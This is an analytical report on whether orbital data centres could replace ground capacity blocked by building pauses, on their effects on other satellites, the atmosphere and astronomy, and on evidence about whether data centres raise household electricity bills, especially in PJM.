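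Musk has been far too optimistic about Starship before. In September 2019 he said he wanted it to reach orbit within six months, but it took seven years. SpaceX's legal filings have been more accurate. In its June prospectus, the company expected Starship to start delivering satellites to orbit in the second half of 2026, and it did so in September. The prospectus's "as early as 2028" is therefore a more useful date than Musk's, though it refers to the first deployments and gives little indication of how many would follow. The FCC's licence allows much longer. Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives 2033 as the date for the first satellites.

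Forethought's condition has held so far. When it published its forecast in the spring, Starship had not reached orbit or brought an upper stage back to the tower. Starship has since done both. Three to five years from then is 2029 to 2031. Forethought thinks orbit could take much, perhaps most, of the new computing during the 2030s. The forecast leaves out the possibility that AI itself transforms the economy. Forethought thinks this could bring the move forward, or delay it if companies first rushed to burn more oil and gas on the ground.

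BCG bases its forecast on a NASA scale that rates a technology from 1, a basic idea, to 9, proven in operation. BCG rates launch at 8 and expects it to reach 9 within two years. It rates batteries, radiation protection and communications at 7 and expects them to reach 9 in two to five years. It rates cooling at 6, with five to ten years needed, and repair in orbit at 4 or 5, with more than ten years needed.

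Those ratings are probably too harsh on cooling. BCG assumes a 100 kW satellite needs about 400 square metres of radiator, four times the area worked out earlier, although it concedes that SpaceX's 110-square-metre design suggests faster progress. Operators who plan to replace satellites instead of fixing them need not wait for repair technology. The launch rating, by contrast, can seem more encouraging than it should. It means that the rockets nearly work, but even a rocket that works perfectly would carry very little computing if it flew only 25 times a year.

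Other companies and countries are further from launching at scale or have said less about when they will. Google and Planet plan to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Blue Origin has applied to operate 51,600 data-centre satellites, according to The Next Web. It plans to launch them on its own rocket, New Glenn, but at the end of June it was still explaining how the rocket would return to flight, according to a headline on the page of Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026). China plans a "space cloud" by 2030, BCG reports, but that term doesn't specify a capacity.

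### Can orbit replace what a pause blocks?

Orbital data centres cannot replace a meaningful part of the computing that pauses block while the pauses last. Most pauses last a year or two, so one that began in December 2026 would be over by the end of 2028. Suppose that in 2028 SpaceX flew Starship 50 times, ten times as often as in 2026, with 100 tonnes of AI satellites on each flight. Those flights would deliver about 280 MW at 18 kg per kilowatt, the estimate for AI1 at its original rating, or 125 MW at 40 kg per kilowatt. By comparison, the town board in Lysander, New York, paused a single project of 300 MW, and nearly 12 GW was waiting for grid connections across the state.

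A pause could still lead builders to choose orbit for later projects if it made building on the ground expensive enough. On Forethought's estimates, with launches at $250 per kilogram, a pause would have to add $10.6 billion, or 28%, to the five-year cost of a gigawatt of grid-powered computing before orbit matched it. Chips cost the same in both places, so the whole increase would have to come from buildings, cooling and power, which would nearly double in cost. The gap is wider at today's prices, at which BCG estimates that orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as the ground.

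Delaying a ground site also costs money, but on the assumptions used earlier, orbit would pay better only if the ground site opened more than three years after the orbital one.

The SpaceX prospectus cites a benchmark of about two years to build a 100 MW data centre on an empty site. A builder ready to start in December 2026 would therefore open at the end of 2028, or at the end of 2030 after a two-year pause. Orbit would be the better choice only if orbital computing were on sale by the end of 2027. SpaceX hopes to launch its first AI1 satellite around then, and nobody expects launches to cost as little as $250 per kilogram so soon.

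Slow grid connections favour orbit more than a short pause on building does. Space Insider estimates that a new large data centre in the United States or Europe waits five to eight years for a connection. A company that joined the queue in 2026 would get power between 2031 and 2034, so an orbital service would have to start between 2028 and 2031 to open three years earlier. The later part of that range overlaps with Forethought's forecast for cheap launches. But a builder can avoid the queue by generating power on site, which adds much less to the cost than going to orbit. Orbit would become the next-cheapest option only if a pause covered a wide area and blocked those sites too.

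As long as most of the country remains open to construction, a builder stopped by a pause in one place can build in another county or state. This can be quick. SpaceX brought the first part of its Colossus data centre online in 122 days by converting an existing factory, and the first part of Colossus II in 91 days. SpaceX has the most to gain from orbital computing, but it was still spending most of its capital on the ground in the first three months of 2026, when its AI business spent $7.7 billion on capital projects and its rocket business spent $1.1 billion.

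A pause would move much computing to orbit only if it lasted into the 2030s and covered most places where AI companies can build. The national halt that Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez propose has no fixed end, so it could last that long. But it would apply only in the United States, and a company with chips to install could build abroad without waiting for Starship.

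## Weighing the effects on other satellites, the atmosphere and astronomy

Orbital data centres affect people who don't use them. They fly at the same altitudes as other operators' satellites, their old hardware burns up in the upper atmosphere, and they cross astronomers' view of the sky. The US agency that approved SpaceX's plan declined to assess most of these effects.

### From application to licence

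SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to fly up to a million satellites between 500 and 2,000 km above the Earth. Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (AAS), which represents professional astronomers, opposed the plan over debris, collisions and harm to astronomy, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). Amazon and Viasat also had commercial reasons to object, because they compete with SpaceX in satellite communications. After SpaceX answered its critics in March, the Center for Space Environmentalism (2026), a campaign group, complained that the company had dismissed environmental concerns as "baseless fearmongering".

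The FCC approved Starmind on 25 November in order DA 26-1273, which authorised six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 km. The satellites will communicate mainly by laser. They may use radio only for backup and emergency control, and must stop transmitting if they cause harmful interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

The licence sets four deadlines. The last column of the table shows how many Starship flights each stage would take at 40 satellites a flight, without counting replacements for satellites that wear out.

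| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Starship flights since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | 1 |
| November 2035 | 100,000 (10%) | 2,500 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 (50%) | 10,000 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 12,500 |

The first deadline is very easy to meet and the others are extremely hard. SpaceX did not have to post a bond, according to Glenn Canales (2026) of the newsletter *Satellite Insights*, who used to work at Viasat. Missing a deadline would therefore put the licence at risk, but SpaceX would not lose a deposit.

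The FCC's most important condition concerns altitude. It accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two bands below 600 km, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). The other four bands start at 686 km, and SpaceX must submit a final debris plan and have its licence modified before it can use them. Canales points out that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites above 600 km. SpaceX therefore cannot yet launch most of the million satellites that the FCC has approved in principle. The agency was similarly cautious in January, when it put off a decision on 14,988 Starlink satellites meant for orbits above 600 km, according to SatNews (2026).

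### Who weighs the other harms

The FCC said that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). There is a reasonable legal argument for this, because Congress created the FCC to regulate communications, its staff are not atmospheric chemists, and courts can overturn decisions that go beyond an agency's powers.

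However, the FCC did not apply the same limit to the benefits. It found that Starmind "serves the public interest", partly because the project could attract investment and support US leadership in AI (ABC News, *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*, 2026). Those benefits are as unrelated to radio as effects on ozone are. If an agency counts wide benefits but only narrow harms, its public interest finding is weak evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms.

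In December 2022, the FCC required SpaceX to coordinate with the National Science Foundation over optical astronomy as a condition of its second-generation Starlink licence. The International Dark-Sky Association sued over the licence, arguing that the FCC should have carried out an environmental review. A federal appeals court sided with the FCC in 2024, so objectors to Starmind would probably find it hard to win in court.

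Other agencies cover only parts of the problem. The FAA licenses launches and the return of spacecraft built to survive re-entry, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) licenses satellites that photograph the Earth. Neither is responsible for judging the effects of hundreds of thousands of satellites burning up. *Astronomy* magazine described this gap in *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space*, about another satellite the FCC licensed in July despite a petition from the AAS. Brian Weeden of the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation, told the magazine that new kinds of mission fit poorly into a system built for launch, spectrum and imaging. Congress has spent a decade considering proposals to fix this without passing one.

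The AAS says the FCC should consider optical and infrared astronomy because no other licensing agency can. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, asked for a "robust technical review" covering launches, re-entry and the combined effect on the night sky, rather than a ban on orbital data centres. It lists nine companies planning such data centres, five of them American. If the FCC treats the next applications in the same way, it could approve each one without anyone adding up their effects.

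### Collisions in a crowded orbit

Many operators want the dawn–dusk orbit for its constant sunlight, but it has limited room. At an altitude of 700 km the orbit is about 44,000 km around, so a ring with one satellite every 10 km holds about 4,400. The roughly 499,000 satellites that SpaceX plans for sun-following orbits would take more than 110 such rings, stacked at slightly different heights or tilted slightly against each other. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres long, according to Szondy, and at orbital speed it would cover the 10 km to its neighbour in 1.3 seconds.

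One operator can manage this because satellites in the same ring move together. The danger comes from other traffic. A satellite can follow the line between day and night in either direction, so if two operators chose opposite directions at the same height, their satellites would meet almost head-on over the equator, at nearly 15 km per second. Satellites on other orbits and fragments of old rockets also cross the rings. The first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026).

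SpaceX's main protection is automatic avoidance. Its Starlink satellites made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, when the fleet numbered around 7,000, a rate of roughly 40 per satellite per year. At that rate, a million satellites would make 40 million a year, or more than one a second. Part of this total reflects caution, because SpaceX moves its satellites at a far lower risk of collision than the 1 in 10,000 that many operators use. The rate could be lower if SpaceX chose emptier altitudes, or higher if several companies built constellations of this size. Many of the moves would also change the predictions that other operators rely on. The FCC has required operators to share tracking data since July, according to Breaking Defense (2026), but this helps only if other operators can process the updates in time.

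Failed satellites cannot steer to avoid collisions. If 1% of a million satellites lost control, there would be 10,000 dead ones, about as many as all the working Starlinks today. According to NASA, debris below 600 km usually falls back within several years, but at 800 km it often takes centuries. A dead Starmind satellite should fall faster than ordinary debris, perhaps roughly ten times as fast, because it would weigh only three to five tonnes and its 1,000 or so square metres of panel would catch more of the thin air as it tumbled. Even so, it could spend a decade or more at 800 km and would cross every lower ring on its way down.

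When a dead Russian satellite hit a working Iridium communications satellite in 2009, the collision left around 2,000 fragments large enough to track. The astrophysicist Adam Becker warned in the ABC News report of a cascade in which debris from one crash causes others. This would probably take years or decades, leaving time to stop launching satellites but not to remove the fragments already in orbit. Becker also thinks SpaceX will never launch a million satellites. If he is right, the risk of collisions will be much smaller.

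The FCC found that Starmind complies with its debris rules, but those rules were written with much smaller fleets in mind. A fleet of a million satellites would be harmful at a failure rate that is harmless for 100. SpaceX must report twice a year how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often operators acted to avoid a close approach. The number of failures above 600 km would be the most useful figure to watch.

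### Metal and soot in the upper atmosphere

A satellite that re-enters the atmosphere mostly turns into vapour and fine metal particles 50 to 80 km up. Its aluminium forms aluminium oxide, which can speed up the chlorine reactions that destroy ozone. The particles take years, perhaps decades, to sink. In *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (2023), Murphy and colleagues sampled the stratosphere from aircraft and found aluminium and other spacecraft metals in about 10% of the larger sulphuric acid particles there.

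Amazon's figure of 550 replacements a day for a full constellation implies about 200,000 re-entries a year. If each satellite weighed two tonnes, near the low end of estimates for SpaceX's design, 400,000 tonnes of hardware would burn up each year, while meteoroids bring in about 12,000 tonnes. Ferreira and colleagues calculated in *Potential Ozone Depletion From Satellite Demise During Atmospheric Reentry in the Era of Mega-Constellations* (2024) that a 250 kg satellite produces about 30 kg of aluminium oxide particles, and that all the satellites that re-entered in 2022 produced 17 tonnes. At the same ratio of particles to satellite mass, Starmind would produce nearly 50,000 tonnes a year.

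That is only a rough estimate. Satellites made mostly of silicon cells, copper and carbon fibre would leave less aluminium and more of other materials, whose effects are even less understood. Scientists have not measured how fast these particles destroy ozone in the real stratosphere. A pilot fleet of 100 satellites, replaced every five years, would add only about 40 tonnes of hardware a year, which is small compared with the mass that re-enters today. The time to settle the question is between a pilot fleet and a full one, but the licence does not require a study then.

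Granting SpaceX's deferred request to leave some satellites in orbit would reduce this pollution. But satellites parked in high orbits remain a collision hazard. Sending a satellite from 700 km into orbit around the Sun with electric thrusters requires a change of speed of about 7.5 km per second, which uses roughly a quarter of the satellite's mass in propellant, compared with about 1% for bringing it down.

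Launches pollute the same layers of the atmosphere. Starship burns methane, which produces less soot than the kerosene in SpaceX's Falcon rockets, but soot released in the stratosphere stays there for years and absorbs sunlight. In *The Climate and Ozone Impacts of Black Carbon Emissions From Global Rocket Launches* (2022), Maloney and colleagues modelled 10,000 tonnes of rocket soot a year and found that it would warm parts of the stratosphere by more than 1 °C and reduce ozone over the northern hemisphere.

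SpaceX's plan to add 100 GW a year would take about 10,000 Starship flights annually, each burning around 5,000 tonnes of propellant. If half of that burns in or above the stratosphere, 0.4 grams of soot per kilogram of propellant would produce 10,000 tonnes of soot a year, the amount that Maloney and colleagues modelled. Studies often assume about 20 grams per kilogram for kerosene engines, so Starship's engines would have to be more than fifty times cleaner to stay below that amount. They may be, but showing it would require public measurements of their soot at high altitude.

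### Streaks, heat and radio noise

Satellites spoil astronomical images mainly because they reflect sunlight after the ground below has gone dark. The effect lasts longer for higher satellites. At the equator, satellites passing overhead at 550 km, a typical Starlink altitude, stay sunlit until about 20 minutes after the sky becomes fully dark, compared with about 50 minutes at 1,000 km. Satellites nearer the horizon where the Sun set stay lit for longer, and the same happens in reverse before dawn.

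Starmind satellites would also be bigger. SpaceX's design has about five times the solar power of its newest Starlink, so if the panels reflected light in the same way, it would appear about five times as bright, or about 1.7 magnitudes brighter. The AAS fears "extremely bright objects" that stay visible for longer, according to ABC News. The brightness will depend on the angle and finish of the panels. SpaceX has made its Starlinks fainter by using darker materials and changing how they face the Earth. It could try the same with Starmind, although panels that must face the Sun are harder to adjust.

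The number of satellites matters as well as their brightness. Assuming satellites are spread evenly around the Earth, 6,000 to 10,000 of a million Starminds would be more than 30 degrees above an observer's horizon at any moment, compared with about 40 of today's Starlinks. Many would be in the Earth's shadow in the middle of the night, but near dusk and dawn a telescope with a wide view would record several streaks in almost every exposure. Software can mask a streak but can't recover what was behind it. Surveys for asteroids approaching from near the Sun's direction have to observe at twilight, when the problem is worst.

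Satellites affect space telescopes too. Borlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Satellite megaconstellations will threaten space-based astronomy*, simulated 560,000 satellites, fewer than SpaceX's licence allows. They estimated that the satellites would leave trails in about 40% of the Hubble telescope's images and about 96% of those from three newer telescopes.

Waste heat from orbital data centres is a problem for infrared astronomy that earlier constellations hardly posed. A radiator at 60 °C emits most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 micrometres, within one of the few infrared bands that pass through the atmosphere to telescopes on the ground. It glows whenever the computers are running, even when the satellite is in the Earth's shadow.

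Starmind's transmissions are less of a concern for radio astronomers because its radios are only for backup. But satellite electronics also leak radio waves by accident. Bassa and colleagues (2024), in *Bright unintended electromagnetic radiation from second-generation Starlink satellites*, found that this leakage was up to 32 times brighter from the newer Starlinks than from the first generation. Good shielding could limit the leakage from a satellite running 120 kW of computers, but it would add mass.

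### Is computing in orbit greener?

SpaceX says orbital computing would do less environmental harm than building on the ground, and Starcloud has claimed a tenfold saving in carbon dioxide. Both claims rest on solar power, which needs no fuel once the satellite is in orbit. Whether the claims hold depends on the emissions from building and launching the satellite, and on the kind of power its solar panels replace.

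Burning Starship's propellant releases about 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide per flight, or 30 kg for each kilogram of a 100-tonne payload. Making the methane and liquid oxygen adds perhaps 40%. The table compares the emissions from powering one kilowatt of chips for five years. It leaves out the chips and buildings, and assumes a ground site uses 20% more power than its chips do. The orbital rows include mass-produced solar panels and structure, and 38% extra hardware to allow for failures.

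| Source of power | Tonnes of CO₂ per kilowatt over five years |
|---|---|
| Gas generators on site | about 24 |
| Average US grid | about 19 |
| Satellite at 40 kg per kilowatt | about 4 |
| Satellite at 10 kg per kilowatt | about 2 |
| Solar and wind power on the ground | about 2 |

On these figures, orbital data centres emit much less than ground data centres powered by gas or the average grid, but no less than those running on clean power. If the satellites are light and mass-produced, launch fuel is not the main problem, though critics sometimes suggest it is.

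Published studies disagree about whether computing in orbit emits more carbon than computing on the ground, mostly because they assume different hardware. Ohs and colleagues (2025) found in *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* that it could emit up to ten times as much, mainly because of launch and re-entry. Propellant alone would add far less for a satellite full of AI chips, so the result depends heavily on the satellite mass needed per processor and on how the study counts re-entry. Aili and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Development of carbon-neutral data centres in space*. To compare such claims, a buyer needs the mass per kilowatt, the emissions from manufacturing and the ground power used for comparison.

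Carbon dioxide is also only part of the environmental impact. The figures in the table exclude soot and metal particles in the stratosphere. Satellites do have the advantage of needing no cooling water.

### Whose law applies, and who pays for damage

A data centre in orbit is still subject to national law, because under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. A Starmind satellite registered by the United States would be subject to US law, and one registered by China to Chinese law. A company based in Europe would still have to follow European data-protection law if it sent customers' data to either.

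The treaty also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, and Article VI requires them to authorise and continuously supervise private missions. The FCC's licence is the main form of authorisation for most American commercial satellites. Because the FCC refuses to consider effects on the atmosphere, the government is responsible for an activity it has only partly examined. Article II bars countries from claiming any part of space as territory. A company that fills a band of orbit with satellites does not own that band, but it can leave little room for anyone else.

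Liability depends on where the damage happens. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, the launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if nobody was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed C$6 million and the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. For damage in orbit, the country making the claim must prove fault, so if a Starmind satellite struck a Canadian one, Canada would have to show that the United States, or SpaceX, had acted carelessly. No such claim followed the 2009 collision, although one of the two satellites was dead and could not manoeuvre.

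The usual US limit on the risk that falling debris will hurt someone is 1 in 10,000 per re-entry. If 200,000 satellites re-entered each year and each only just met that limit, debris would kill or injure about 20 people a year. SpaceX designs its satellites to burn up almost completely, which should make the risk far lower, but in 2024 a 2.5 kg piece of a Starlink landed on a farm in Saskatchewan. A Canadian farmer could ask Canada to bring a claim under the Liability Convention, but the convention excludes citizens of the launching state, so an American would have to sue in a US court.

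The convention defines damage as harm to people or property, so an observatory cannot claim compensation under it for images streaked by satellites. A claim over ozone loss would be very hard to make, because the claimant would have to trace a particular injury to a particular country's satellites.

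## Testing the claim that data centres raise household electricity bills

Campaigners for moratoria often argue that data centres raise household electricity bills. Since June 2025 this has very probably been true in PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Nationally, the most careful study of the ten years to 2024 found no increase, and perhaps a small fall. These results are largely compatible because a data centre lowers some parts of a bill and raises others.

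### What a household pays for

An electricity bill covers energy, capacity and wires. Energy is the electricity itself, and much of its cost is fuel. Capacity is a payment to power plants for being available when demand peaks, whether or not they run. Wires include the high-voltage transmission lines between regions and the distribution lines along each street.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, breaks down the wholesale cost of electricity in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026). In the first half of 2026, a megawatt-hour (MWh, or 1,000 kWh) cost $114.50 wholesale, of which $72.68 was for energy, $19.88 for transmission, $19.61 for capacity and the rest for running the grid. This excludes distribution lines, which the local utility charges for separately.

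State regulators set most household rates. They add up a utility's yearly costs, including a permitted profit on what it has invested, assign each class of customer a share, and divide that share by the electricity they expect the class to buy. Where a utility owns its power plants, customers pay what those plants cost to build and run. In much of PJM, utilities buy from a market instead, and every plant earns the price set by the most expensive plant needed to meet demand.

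### Spreading old costs and adding new ones

A new large customer helps to pay for existing power lines and plants, which lowers everyone else's share, but it may also need new ones, which raises the total cost.

Suppose a utility has yearly costs of $1 billion and sells 10 TWh a year, so the average rate is 10 cents per kWh and a household using 1,000 kWh a month pays $100. A data centre then buys another 2 TWh a year, an average draw of about 230 MW, which brings in $200 million at the old rate. If the data centre adds less than that to the utility's yearly costs, the average rate falls, and if it adds more, the rate rises. An extra $100 million in costs would lower the rate to 9.2 cents, while an extra $400 million would raise it to 11.7 cents and the household's monthly bill to $117.

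The average can fall while household bills rise. Suppose the data centre adds $180 million, which brings the average rate down to 9.8 cents, but has negotiated a price of 6 cents. It pays $120 million, so the other customers must cover $1.06 billion, or 10.6 cents per kWh. What matters to them is whether the data centre pays at least the cost it adds. (A low industrial rate does not prove that households are subsidising it, because a large customer that takes steady power at high voltage is cheaper to serve.)

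In a market, a new customer can also raise the price that all other customers pay. PJM's latest capacity auction cost $16.4 billion at $325 per megawatt per day, which implies that it bought about 138,000 MW of capacity. Each extra dollar on the daily price per megawatt therefore costs PJM's customers about $50 million a year.

### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM buys capacity in advance, using its own forecast of peak demand. The auction prices in the table come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), and the data-centre figures come from Monitoring Analytics. The last column shows how much of the data-centre load was growth that PJM added to the load already embedded in its forecast.

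| Year beginning in June | Price per MW per day | Data-centre load in the forecast (MW) | Of which added growth (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | | |
| 2025 | $269.92 | 7,927 | 4,654 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 11,993 | 7,892 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 17,071 | 13,018 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 21,470 | 16,436 |

Temporary caps held down the last three prices, which would otherwise have gone higher.

To estimate how much of the cost comes from data centres, the monitor reruns each auction without their load. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, describes these reruns as sensitivity analyses. The estimated cost from data centres is $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion, or 38%, and $29.4 billion over the last four auctions, or 46%.

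Data centres account for about 16% of the capacity that PJM bought in the latest auction. Their share of the cost is much larger because supply is tight, so a modest amount of extra demand raises the price of every megawatt. The reruns assume that owners would have offered the same power plants without data centres, which is reasonable over a year or two. Over a longer period, low prices would have led some owners to close plants, so the reruns probably overstate the lasting effect.

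Data centres pay for capacity too, so other customers do not pay the whole $6.3 billion. At $325 per megawatt per day, data centres would pay about $2.5 billion a year for the 21,470 MW in the forecast. Other customers would pay the remaining $3.8 billion if all of those data centres opened, and more if fewer did.

The monitor estimates that data centres added $11.11 to the wholesale cost of each MWh in the first half of 2026. That is about $11 for a household using 1,000 kWh a month, if the utility passes on the average cost. Households may pay somewhat more, because many utilities assign capacity costs according to use at peak times, when air conditioners are running. The estimate also covers only capacity costs. Joseph Bowring, head of Monitoring Analytics, told the industry news site Utility Dive that data centres had raised energy and transmission costs as well.

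Some reports attribute far more to data centres. *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026), a Bloomberg article on Energy Connects, attributed to them the whole rise in PJM's wholesale cost from $77.78 per MWh in the first quarter of 2025 to $136.53 in the first quarter of 2026. Between the first halves of those years, the cost rose by $38.34 per MWh, and the data-centre capacity cost that the monitor measured could explain at most 29% of that. Energy accounted for $23.47 of the rise, mostly because of a winter spike. It cost $155 per MWh in January but only $40 to $48 from March to June, less than the average for the first half of 2025. Data centres use nearly the same amount of power all year, so they cannot be the main reason for a spike that had passed by March, though their load leaves less spare supply in a cold spell.

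The research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells energy data, mainly blames PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that the model's errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. This estimate is compatible with the monitor's. If both the extra demand and the faulty model were needed to produce such high prices, removing either would have saved billions, and the two savings cannot be added together.

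High prices should attract new power plants, but they have done so slowly. New Jersey's investigation found that the prospect of market rule changes and uncertainty over data-centre growth had deterred investors. PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* attributes the capacity shortage to surging data-centre demand and supply-chain problems.

### What happened to prices nationally

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) provides the best evidence that data centres did not raise bills in earlier years. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities help to fund. Simply comparing states could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers therefore needed a factor that influenced where data centres were built but was unrelated to electricity prices, and they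 used the 1947 interstate highway plan. Fibre-optic cables follow the highways and data centres need fibre, so states with more planned highway tended to attract more data centres.

After allowing for population and economic output, they found that a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered average household rates by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. The effect was about half as large for 2019 to 2024. As an illustration, the paper says data centres cut the average household's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024, but this figure uses the larger estimate for 2015 to 2024. The estimate for 2019 to 2024 gives a cut of less than 3%.

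The evidence that rates did not rise is stronger than the evidence that they fell. Highway mileage doesn't change from year to year, so the method cannot fully account for lasting differences between states, such as climate or utility regulation. When the researchers compared each state with itself over time, the effect was close to zero. A test for effects on neighbouring states was too weak to be conclusive.

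Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government laboratory, and the consultancy Brattle publish a broader survey of prices. Watten and colleagues report that its 2025 edition found that prices tended to rise less than average in states where electricity use grew. That is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that new customers help to pay for existing equipment. The newest edition, LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), covers prices up to 2025. According to Utility Dive (2026), it found that, after inflation, average US electricity prices were 3% higher than in 2019 and 6% lower than in 2010. Before inflation, average household rates rose 33% between 2019 and 2025.

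### Forecasts for Virginia and Texas

Virginia has the most data centres of any state, and they use more than a fifth of its electricity. Its household rates have risen about as fast as the national average, according to Watten and colleagues. The state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that data centres were paying their share of the costs under existing rates. But it expected growth in data centres to be expensive, because utilities would have to build power plants and lines they would not otherwise need. It estimated that by 2040 this could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to the bill of a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility.

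*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modelled the effect of 371 data-centre projects announced in Texas, which would need 38.9 GW by 2030. In one representative case, the projects added 1.64 cents per kWh to household costs, or about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest.

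In one variation on the Texas result, allowing new gas plants near the data centres cut the increase to 0.92 cents, because the extra supply held down the wholesale price. In another, leaving data centres out of the group that shares transmission costs raised the increase to 1.87 cents, because the data centres no longer helped households pay for the lines.

The Texas figures are probably too high as a forecast, because they assume that every announced project opens. The 38.9 GW is about 70% of the average power drawn by all the world's data centres in 2025. The chief executive of Vistra, a large power producer, said in November that speculative requests had inflated connection queues, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*).

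### Why the studies disagree

The period each study covers explains much of the difference. Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024, and the first large rise in PJM's capacity price reached customers in June 2025, so their study could not detect the effect that Monitoring Analytics measures.

The effect on prices also varies by region. Rhodium Group, a research firm, finds that growth in electricity use is associated with lower prices nationally, but that planned data centres have already raised prices in PJM. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, cites an official forecast that national electricity sales will be about 10% higher in 2027 than in 2023, with the growth concentrated in Texas and the mid-Atlantic states.

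The studies also measure different costs. Watten and colleagues measure the average household rate, which includes the cost of old lines and plants that more customers can now share. The monitor measures the cost of capacity, where one more megawatt of demand can raise the price of every other megawatt. In the same year, a data centre can raise capacity costs and lower each household's share of the cost of the wires, and household bills show only the net effect.

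Forecasters disagree mainly about whether new power plants will cost more than existing ones. Watten and colleagues expect rates to fall where new plants are cheaper than the present average and utilities can build them freely, but they warn that gas turbine backlogs, scarce transformers and tariffs on solar panels could reverse the effect. JLARC assumes that growth will be costly. Recent prices in PJM support that assumption, at least while turbines and transformers remain scarce.

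### Separating data centres from other causes

Household bills would have risen in many places without data centres. California's rates rose by more than 6 cents per kWh after inflation between 2019 and 2025, although the state added few data centres for its size. This was the largest increase that LBNL highlights. Utilities there spent heavily on wildfire prevention. They also sold less electricity as more homes installed solar panels, so they spread the cost of the grid over fewer kilowatt-hours.

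Maine's rates rose by more than 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. LBNL attributes the increase in 2025 to storm repairs, payments to community solar subscribers and higher natural gas prices. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* describes poor planning and slow permitting as older problems that data centre demand makes worse.

A resident can check these causes against the charges on a bill. The largest data centres connect directly to the high-voltage grid, so a higher distribution charge usually comes from poles, storm repairs and ageing local equipment. A higher energy charge often reflects a higher gas price. If the capacity charge has jumped since June 2025 and the utility is in PJM, data centres are a likely cause. Higher transmission charges are harder to interpret, since a new power line may serve a data centre, replace an old line or do both. Transmission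 costs in PJM rose by 5.6% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while capacity costs tripled.

### Who pays if the data centre never opens

Utilities and grid operators must prepare for data centres years before they open. The table uses the earlier example, in which the data centre would add $180 million a year to a utility's costs. Of this, $120 million is assumed to be for new lines and plant and $60 million for fuel.

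| What happens | Yearly cost | Sales | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data centre opens in full | $1.18 billion | 12 TWh | 9.8 cents |
| It opens at half size | $1.15 billion | 11 TWh | 10.5 cents |
| It never opens | $1.12 billion | 10 TWh | 11.2 cents |

If the data centre never opens, a household using 1,000 kWh a month pays $112 instead of the original $100. The extra charge can last for decades because regulators usually let a utility recover the cost of investments that were reasonable when it made them. Watten and colleagues note that Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought minimum bills or long-term contracts from large customers to limit this risk.

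PJM's customers are already committed to paying for capacity meant for data centres that may never open. In the auction for the year beginning in June 2027, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor then attributed to data centres was for unbuilt ones, according to Utility Dive. Much of the money goes to power plants that already exist. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast, and warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs.

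Pauses on building data centres can also leave customers with these costs. Utility Dive reported that Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency, listed moratoria among the reasons data-centre projects are becoming less certain. A pause avoids the spending if it comes before a utility has committed money, but if it comes after the substation is finished, other customers may have to pay for it unless the developer's contract covers the cost.

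### Facts to ask one utility for

A legislator or resident can find out which effect is likely to be stronger locally by asking the utility or its regulator a few questions. Much of the information is in the utility's requests for rate increases and its long-term supply plan, but contracts with data centres are often confidential.

- How much spare capacity do the power plants and lines have at the hours of highest demand? A data centre that fits within it costs little to serve.
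- Does the utility own its plants, or does it buy energy and capacity in a market? In a market, growth elsewhere in the region can raise local bills.
- What would the data centre add to yearly costs, and how much would it pay? The regulator can compare the two only if the utility separates the lines and plants it needs for the data centre from those it would have built anyway.
- How much of the forecast growth has a signed contract behind it, with money that the developer loses if it withdraws?
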